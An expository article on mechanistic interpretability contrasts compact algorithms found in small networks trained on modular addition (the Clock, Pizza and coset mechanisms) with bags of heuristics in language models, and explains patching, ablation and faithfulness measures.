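# Single algorithms in small networks and bundles of heuristics in language models

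## Algorithms, heuristics and circuits in trained networks

A neural network learns its task from examples. Engineers choose the architecture, and training adjusts the parameters, the numbers that determine what the network outputs, but nobody writes down the steps the finished network uses to turn an input into an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

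In small networks trained on a single task, such as modular addition (clock arithmetic, where the sum wraps round after a fixed number), researchers have found a compact procedure that handles every input. In language models trained on large amounts of text, researchers who looked at arithmetic or the recall of facts have more often found many partial rules, each of which shifts the answer slightly. A procedure that takes the same steps for every input should also work on inputs that were absent from training, but a collection of partial rules may not.

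### From tokens to logits

Most of the evidence on language models concerns transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer, which predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it, as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. However, OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

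A transformer first splits text into tokens from its vocabulary. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word or a number, and each model has its own way of splitting. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The smaller Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. The prompt "226 - 68 =" is therefore four tokens long, and the answer, 158, is one token, so the model has to produce the whole number at once instead of digit by digit.

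Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then changes this vector, and its current value at a token position is called the residual stream. Layers change the stream only by adding to it, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. The research on arithmetic relies heavily on this fact.

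Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and copy information from the stream at one token into the stream at the same or a later token. At the equals sign in "226 - 68 =", the stream contains no information about 226 until a head copies that information there. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons has an output vector, which training has fixed, and an activation, a number that depends on the current contents of the stream. The layer multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation, adds up the results, and writes the total into the stream.

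After the last layer, unembedding turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A further formula converts the logits into probabilities. Unembedding is linear apart from a rescaling step, so a neuron's output vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others in a fixed pattern, and the effects of different neurons add together. Effects on probabilities do not add in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability. They therefore prefer to measure small contributions in logits.

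### Two ways to do one sum

When researchers look for an algorithm in a network, they mean a single procedure that produces the answer for every input of a task by the same steps. Column subtraction is an example. To compute 226 - 68, a child starts in the ones column and borrows ten to get 16 - 8 = 8, then borrows again in the tens column to get 11 - 6 = 5. That leaves 1 in the hundreds column, so the result is 158. The same steps solve every other subtraction.

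A heuristic is a simple rule that covers only some inputs or only partly narrows down the answer. For example, in 226 − 68, both numbers are even, so the result is even, which leaves 501 of the 1,001 whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. A rule that the result is from 150 to 180 leaves 31. Together, the two rules leave 16 candidates, including the correct answer, 158.

Heuristics can nevertheless settle the matter if there are enough of them. Add two more invented rules, that the result ends in 8 (because 16 - 8 = 8) and that it lies between 140 and 165, and let each rule add 1 to the logit of every number it permits:

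| Candidate | Even | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 140 to 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 148 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No rule contains the answer, but together the rules put 158 first by a margin of 1. Without the rule about the last digit, the eight even numbers from 150 to 164 would tie for first place, whereas 158 would still lead alone without the rule about evenness, because any number that ends in 8 is even. Researchers call such a collection, in which many small contributions add up to the answer, a bag of heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) popularised the term in this field. It argues that Llama3-8B does arithmetic this way and reports a neuron that favours results between 150 and 180.

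Algorithms and heuristics differ by degree. Suppose a network has one mechanism that computes the last digit of every sum and another that estimates every sum to within 4. Each is a heuristic because it doesn't determine the sum on its own. Together they determine every sum by the same steps, because the estimate leaves nine consecutive candidates and no two of them share a last digit. Whether to call the pair two heuristics or one algorithm is mostly a choice of words.

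It is more useful to ask how many mechanisms act, how much of the input each one covers, and how short a description of the whole can be, because these can vary independently. The pair just imagined has two mechanisms, full coverage and a short description. A thousand neurons that each respond to results in their own window of thirty numbers are many mechanisms with narrow coverage, but if the windows are evenly spaced, one sentence describes them all. A network that has stored the capitals of two hundred countries also has many mechanisms with narrow coverage, but its shortest description is not much shorter than the list of capitals. A large number of active neurons therefore does not by itself rule out an algorithm.

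### Reading activations and changing them

To find out which parts of a network produce an answer, researchers read its activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt) or overwrite them and see how the output changes.

A linear probe tests whether some property, such as whether the correct answer is even, can be predicted from a network's activations. Researchers run many prompts through the network, save the activations at one layer and position, and train a linear classifier on them to predict the property. If the classifier succeeds on fresh prompts, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With a good enough instrument, someone could recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond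 represents the word.

The logit lens applies the network's own unembedding step to a vector from an intermediate layer, so it needs no training. For the residual stream, it gives the tokens that the model would favour if the computation stopped there. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third at the token "Tower" after layer 20. For a single neuron's output vector, it gives the tokens whose logits the neuron raises, so a researcher can check whether a neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 also promotes those numbers. But later layers can overwrite what the lens finds, and a vector that serves mainly as input to a later layer may not resemble any token.

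Activation patching changes a model's computation to find which components carry particular information. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation (say, the output of one MLP layer) replaced by its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats the swap for every other component.

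The components that such an experiment can detect depend on how the two prompts differ. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the components that track the language, but would miss any that behave identically on both prompts. This is easy to overlook in arithmetic. Patching from "224 - 68 =" (answer 156) into "226 - 68 =" (answer 158) will not detect a rule for even answers or a rule for answers between 150 and 180, because both rules apply equally to 156 and 158.

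The direction of the swap also matters. Copying activations from the altered prompt into the normal run identifies parts that are necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the normal run into the altered one identifies parts that are sufficient to restore it. If a component C needs signals from both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does not repair it. If C needs a signal from only one of them, corrupting either one alone has no effect, because the other still supplies the signal. A researcher who tested only for necessity would then conclude that A and B are both irrelevant.

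Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of prompts, and resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on another prompt, which makes it a form of patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, stress that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the prompts. If every prompt is a sum, for example, mean ablation preserves the information that a number should come next, while zero ablation removes it. Zero ablation can also push the network into internal states that ordinary text never produces. With any of the three methods, disabling a neuron can disturb more than the function under study, as Millière and Buckner warn, because a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated things.

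### Circuits and the faithfulness score

Researchers usually use these experiments to identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they claim carries out a task. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLP layers or neurons and whose edges are the flow of information between them, so a circuit is a subgraph. Nikankin and colleagues define a circuit as a minimal subset, but Heimersheim and Nanda write that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest one and test only whether the components are sufficient for the task.

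The standard test is faithfulness: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the full model's behaviour remains. The common formula, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopt for their benchmark of interpretability methods, is

F = (score of the circuit alone - score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model - score with everything ablated)

If the score is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and the full model scores 6, the fully ablated model scores 1, and the circuit alone scores 5, then F = (5 - 1) / (6 - 1) = 0.8. Without subtracting the ablated model's score, even an empty circuit would get 1/6. F is 0 when the circuit only matches the fully ablated model's score and 1 when it matches the full model's. F can also fall outside this range. Some components lower the score, so a circuit that omits them might score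 7, which gives F = 1.2.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how one ablates. Miller and colleagues re-examined the most studied circuit in any language model, which lets GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, keeping to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the scores. Since the same circuit can score so differently, a faithfulness figure means little without the ablation method.

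The score F also means little without the size of the circuit, since the whole network trivially scores 1. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 80% of the performance from 1% of the components than by 90% from 10%. Mueller and colleagues compute F at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. A community competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) ranked its entries with the same benchmark. It is harder to say how the score behaves when a great many parts each add a little.

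Researchers developed these tools on simple cases. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and no MLP neurons, having had much less success with MLP layers, and Heimersheim and Nanda's explanations use circuits with two or three parts. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when many components contribute and the researcher records only whether the final answer changed, an important component can look unimportant because removing it does not cross the threshold for changing the answer, and a minor one can look decisive because removing it happens to cross that threshold. Even with only four invented rules for one subtraction, one rule looked useless when deleted. It is therefore unclear what methods developed on single mechanisms measure when there are hundreds.

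## Small transformers that learned modular addition by Fourier analysis

Modular addition is the task for which researchers have the most complete account of what a trained network computes. Modulo 113, for example, 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and similar exact tasks. Accuracy on unseen cases often stayed low long after the networks had fitted their training examples perfectly, then rose sharply, a pattern the researchers called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

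The transformer had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and a residual stream of 128 numbers. It received three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and produced 113 logits at the equals sign, one for each possible sum modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, about 3,830 pairs, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), and was tested on the rest. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps improving the answers. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but approached 100% on the test pairs only after around 10,000 epochs.

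Nanda and colleagues measured performance mostly by loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss on an input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. The trained network's test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it gave every correct answer a probability close to 1.

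### Addition as rotation

If the numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, adding b is a rotation by b places. Sums past 112 wrap around to the right place without an extra step. Consecutive numbers can also be k places apart instead of one, because 113 is prime, so the numbers still occupy 113 different positions. The number k is the frequency, and a number a sits at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113. The sine and cosine of this angle are a Fourier feature of a.

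Nanda and colleagues claim that the network uses these angles as follows:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into its starting vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) at a few frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products according to the angle-addition identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

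3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when c equals a + b modulo 113, so the correct answer gets the highest logit. The network needs its attention heads and neurons for step 2, which multiplies one input by another. Step 3 needs no such multiplication, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate c and can be stored in fixed weights. Nanda and colleagues named the procedure Fourier multiplication, and later papers often call it the Clock algorithm. Some researchers have proposed that GPT-J, a pretrained language model, adds ordinary numbers in a similar way.

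In principle, one frequency is enough, but the margin is tiny. Take 70 + 60 again, with the correct answer 17, and use only frequency 14. The candidate 25 is 8 places away, and 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn, so its cosine is cos(2π/113) = 0.9985. The correct answer wins by only 0.0015. Every other single frequency has the same problem with a different rival. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, and the table gives the cosines for the correct answer and two rivals:

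| Frequency | 17 (correct) | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 rules out 25 as a close rival, but with those two frequencies alone, 33 would trail the correct answer by just 0.045. With all five weighted equally, 33 is still the closest rival, but it trails by 2.41. To put the correct answer 10 logits ahead, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosine by about 6,500, while a network with these five would have to multiply each cosine by about 4. Weight decay penalizes large multipliers.

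### Evidence from the weights and activations

The first clue was periodicity. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, to the embedding. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies had a non-negligible size, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention patterns and neuron activations were also periodic in a and b. Over all 12,769 inputs, the logits had only 20 Fourier components of significant size, four for each of the five frequencies. This periodicity alone is weak evidence that the network adds by Fourier analysis, because a network could contain waves and combine them in some other way.

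The matrix that converts the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits depends almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Rebuilding the matrix from these ten left an error below 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues then checked what the neurons supply along each direction. If the network uses the angle-addition identity, the cosine direction should receive cos(wa) cos(wb) and sin(wa) sin(wb) with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. At frequency 14, the coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. In each of the ten directions, a single cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 4 explained 95% of the variance in all 1.44 million logits (12,769 inputs times 113 candidate answers).

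For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing only sines and cosines of one frequency and their pairwise products explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The neurons for a given frequency affected the logits only through waves of that frequency. A neuron from the group of 44 at frequency 14 therefore raises the logits of answers spaced about 8 apart and lowers those in between. One formula describes the whole group and its contribution for every input, although a single neuron viewed alone looks like a heuristic because it favours dozens of answers at once.

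Two of the attention heads contribute to the multiplication in step 2. The share of attention that each head gives to a rather than b is a wave in both numbers, and the head multiplies this share by the wave it copies. One head does this at frequency 35 and the other at 52, and the neurons form the products for the other frequencies. The remaining two heads only amplify the waves from the embedding. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small, so the network uses these heads to boost it.

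Finally, they altered the network to see whether it depended on the proposed parts and on nothing else:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in each neuron | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove all Fourier components of the logits except those at the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
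| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. The network did worse than uniform guessing without the ten directions, and slightly better than the intact network when they were all that was kept from the MLP. With minus the loss as the score and uniform guessing as the baseline, the faithfulness of the ten directions is 1 to seven decimal places. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

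The account is not exact. The formulas fit 79 neurons poorly, and 5% of the variance in the logits remains unexplained. Nanda and colleagues also ignored the residual connection around the MLP layer. Ablating it raised the loss almost fourfold, to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, but they judged this unimportant because the starting loss was so small and accuracy did not change. Their claim to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm is well supported as an account of the network's answers, but not of every number inside the network.

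### Progress measures and the phases of grokking

Test accuracy stays low and then jumps during grokking, so the jump is hard to predict from test accuracy alone. A progress measure is a quantity that improves smoothly before such a jump and is causally linked to it. Barak and colleagues introduced progress measures in 2022 and derived theirs from theory. Nanda and colleagues instead based two measures on the trained network's algorithm, then calculated them at earlier points in training.

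Restricted loss keeps only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies (and a constant) in the logits, so it shows how well the network would do with just the Fourier algorithm. Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues calculated it on the training pairs, where a memorising network should barely suffer, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies. The two measures divide training into three phases:

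- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss both fall, while restricted loss stays high. The network fits the training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, so the network relies increasingly on the Fourier algorithm for answers it had already memorised. Training and test loss hardly change. The weights shrink overall.
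- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss drops suddenly, and so does the total size of the weights. The network sheds what it had memorised.

The jump in test accuracy thus comes after the network has built the algorithm, when leftover memorisation stops interfering with it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. Memorising requires more weight as the number of training pairs grows, but the Fourier algorithm needs a fixed amount. Their other experiments fit this explanation. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised at once, and those trained on 10% or 20% did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or other regularisation, their transformers never grokked. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with a sharper version of this explanation, in which two circuits compete and weight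 decay favours the one that produces the same logits with smaller weights. From this they predicted, and then observed, that a grokked network returns to memorising if it continues training on too few examples.

Researchers need the finished network's key frequencies to calculate these measures, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will happen.

### Later checks on the claim

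Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on other networks. Four more training runs with different random starting weights all produced the Fourier algorithm, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. The algorithm also appeared in two-layer transformers and for sums modulo 53 and 109. The cosines fit the logits less well in some networks. They explained only 63.9% of the variance in one network trained on 80% of the pairs, and 71% to 74% in networks trained with light dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training.

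A different kind of check is to write down the weights without any training. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network with no attention and one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input. Each neuron k receives cos(x) + cos(y), where x = 2πka/p + φ₁ and y = 2πkb/p + φ₂, p is the modulus, and φ₁ and φ₂ are random phases, which shift the waves sideways. Squaring gives

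(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

Squaring produces the term cos(x + y), which contains a + b, so it does the multiplication that the transformer needed attention and MLP layers for. Each neuron's output weight for candidate c is another cosine, with phase φ₃. If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases cancel in the term for a + b − c, and every neuron's wave peaks at the correct answer. The other terms keep random phases and largely cancel out across neurons, so accuracy rises towards 100% as the network gets wider.

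Gromov then trained networks of this design and found periodic weights whose phases roughly obeyed the same rule. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than networks built from the formula, because training can tune the phases better than random choice. This is strong evidence that the algorithm is sufficient and that training finds it. But his networks use every frequency instead of five. They also grok without weight decay, so grokking does not always require regularisation.

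Theorems about one-hidden-layer networks suggest why training produces waves at all. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends a theorem of Morwani and colleagues from two inputs to any number. The theorem concerns a network's margin, which is the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one on the input where that gap is smallest. Among sufficiently wide networks whose weights have a fixed total size (448 neurons is wide enough for two inputs modulo 113), the one with the largest margin uses every frequency. Each of its neurons uses a single frequency, with phases that add up as in Gromov's rule. When Li and colleagues trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, its weights matched this description. The theorem covers only the best possible weights in networks without attention, so it doesn't explain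 why a transformer ends up using five frequencies.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that the Fourier algorithm is a special case of a more general one. They trained networks to combine operations such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The networks represented each operation as a matrix, multiplied the matrices, and scored each candidate answer by how closely its matrix matched the product. When the operations are rotations, the matrices consist of sines and cosines, and the procedure is the Fourier algorithm. The matrices a network used varied between training runs, as the frequencies did. Analyzing one network therefore identifies the type of algorithm but not the version that another network will learn. Under some other training conditions, networks learn a different algorithm for modular addition.

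### The conditions that made this possible

Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. Five features of the set-up made a full account achievable:

1. Researchers could run every input. With 12,769 pairs, they could plot a neuron's activation over the whole grid and calculate the effect of an ablation exactly, so no result depended on a choice of prompts.
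2. They could guess the right basis, meaning the set of quantities in which the computation looks simple. Modular addition is rotation, which points to sines and cosines, and the plots had visible waves. This fails even for some close relatives of the task. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, studied other operations modulo 97 and found recognisable Fourier patterns for subtraction and multiplication, but no clear pattern for polynomials that do not factorise.
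3. The network trained on one task, so its neurons had no other work to do. A small step beyond this is possible. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer to look up the values of variables and add them modulo 59. The same addition circuit served both variables and plain numbers, and it was 99.94% accurate when they ran it alone.
4. The answer was exact. Every pair has one correct sum, so a proposed algorithm either produces it for all pairs or fails, and Gromov could derive working weights from the definition of the task.
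5. Nothing else in the network mattered. Researchers could delete everything outside the proposed algorithm and the loss fell, so they did not have to separate the algorithm from other mechanisms that also contributed to the answer.

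## Small networks trained under other conditions

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that could learn its own attention patterns, added two numbers modulo a prime, and had one token for each number. Other researchers changed these conditions and compared what the networks learned.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer much like Nanda and colleagues' network. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every token always received the same weight, which lets the attention heads add the vectors for a and b but not multiply them. Both reached 100% accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles in their embeddings. The standard transformer ran the Clock algorithm, but the one with fixed attention ran a different one, which Zhong and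 colleagues named the Pizza algorithm.

The Clock adds two angles, which means multiplying sines and cosines of a by sines and cosines of b. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead. With w = 2πk/59 for frequency k, the midpoint between the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The pair in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre along that direction, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to identify the line closest to the midpoint. The lines divide the disc into thin slices, hence the name.

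The direction is at half the angle of the sum, so the network also has to double it. Absolute values do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. (At 22.5 degrees, for example, the first expression is 0.54 and the second is 0.71.) Absolute values are easy for neurons that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero: two such neurons with opposite signs add up to an absolute value. At one frequency, the logit of candidate c comes out as roughly

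|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock's logit is the same as the Pizza's but without the first factor, and that factor is a weakness of the Pizza. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint is the same even though their sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers modulo 59 are exactly opposite, because 59 is odd, but some come close.

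The network with fixed attention made up for this by running several copies at different frequencies, mainly 3, 17 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 26, the first factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but it is 0.34 at frequency 44 and 0.53 at frequency 3, so the other two copies can still identify the sum. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six. The other three circles were fainter, and each worked best on the pairs that one of the main circles handled worst.

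Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart automatically. Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a with how it responds to the same changes in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should match. Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is low when the logit depends mostly on a − b, as it should in the Pizza because of the extra factor.

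| Measure | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Trained attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the embedding was reduced to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of the network with fixed attention. The Clock formula explained about 75%, even though the network wasn't running the Clock. The cosines fit no better than that in some of Nanda and colleagues' repeat runs. Those networks had trained attention, so they may well have run the Clock, but a fit of that size isn't enough on its own to show whether they did.

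To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and trained attention in varying proportions and varied the network's width from 32 to 512. Networks with mostly trained attention learned the Clock and those with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of trained attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable while each attention weight remains a single number. Near the boundary, some networks may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

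These two algorithms do not cover most of the networks. The embeddings of 34% of one-layer transformers passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circles, as did those of between 6% and 12% of transformers with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along a line or on a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks to future work, so perfect accuracy on modular addition is not enough to conclude that a network is running the Clock.

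### A dispute about reordering objects

Chughtai and colleagues' main evidence for their claim that networks multiply matrices came from a network that learned to combine the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Its logits could be approximated using two sets of matrices. One set contains single numbers, 1 for reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The other contains matrices with 16 entries. This approximation explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the test loss fell by 70% when the researchers used it alone. The embedding had 17 dimensions out of a possible 120, as expected if it represented the single number and the 16 matrix entries.

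Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up with 128 networks for five objects and 100 networks for six, and reached a different conclusion. Suppose someone shuffles five cards twice. To know whether card 1 ends up in place 5, we only need to check whether the place where the first shuffle puts card 1 is the same place from which the second shuffle fills place 5. A single neuron can run this check. One shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place, and the other contributes the negative of the number for its place, so the total is zero exactly when the two places match.

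The reorderings that put card 1 in place 5 form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. For these reorderings, the neuron's total input is zero. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its total is zero or negative, so a positive output rules out card 1 being in place 5, and a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative totals. Knowing the answer for all 25 combinations of card and place identifies the reordering. Each neuron only excludes candidates, as a heuristic does, but together the neurons handle every input by the same steps.

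Stander and colleagues compared each neuron's activations with the cosets of every subgroup, of which there are 156 for five objects and 1,455 for six. More than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and most were almost perfectly constant within them. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects. Stander and colleagues then made changes that should break the proposed mechanism, and others that should not:

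| Change to the network | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | about 22.4 |
| Reverse the signs of both contributions | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

The improvement in the last row is hard to explain if the network multiplies matrices. It makes sense if each neuron tests whether a total is zero, because an absolute value alone can do this.

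The two teams mostly agree on the measurements but interpret them differently. Stander and colleagues also saw activations concentrated on a few sets of matrices. They proved that if a network counts the cosets shared by the true answer and a candidate, its logits will correlate with those the matrix algorithm predicts. Chughtai and colleagues' match between logits and formula therefore supports both accounts. But apart from the 1 and −1 of the swap-counting rule, Stander and colleagues found no matrices in the embeddings and no matrix multiplication in the neurons.

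*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) points out that neurons that are constant on cosets guarantee perfect accuracy only under several additional assumptions, and that Stander and colleagues did not investigate how far trained networks satisfy them. Their interventions are good evidence that the networks depend on cosets, but they do not show that cosets explain everything the networks do. Two teams attributed different algorithms to the same kind of network, even though every input was available and mathematicians understand the task thoroughly.

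### A common template

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and Gromov's hand-built solution are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, and that the coset networks fit the same pattern. The original theorem says that a number can be identified by its remainders on division by numbers with no common factor. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A network could use this to add modulo 91 by finding the sum's remainders for 7 and 13 separately, then intersecting the two sets of candidates.

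The theorem doesn't help with 59 or 113, because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that sit close together on the circle at some frequency. At frequency 11 modulo 66, the numbers fall into six exact groups of 11, and a neuron responds equally to every member of a group. Modulo 67, the members of each group are slightly spread out, so a neuron responds more strongly to some than to others. In both cases, the neurons at each frequency raise the scores of a set of candidate answers that includes the correct one. The sets differ between frequencies, but the correct answer is in all of them, so it gets the highest total score.

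They proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If m frequencies are chosen at random, the correct answer leads every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a lead of 0.1m and a 90% chance of success, this gives six frequencies, close to the five in Nanda and colleagues' network. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks on many moduli, prime and composite, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

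McCracken and colleagues also tested networks with up to four layers. In networks made only of MLP layers, they could replace every neuron with the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and accuracy stayed at 100%. In transformers this worked only for the first layer, because neurons in later layers also contained waves in a + b. The experiments also explain why Gromov's networks used every frequency while Nanda and colleagues' network used five. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every frequency, but adding an embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number. McCracken and colleagues do not know why these additions have that effect.

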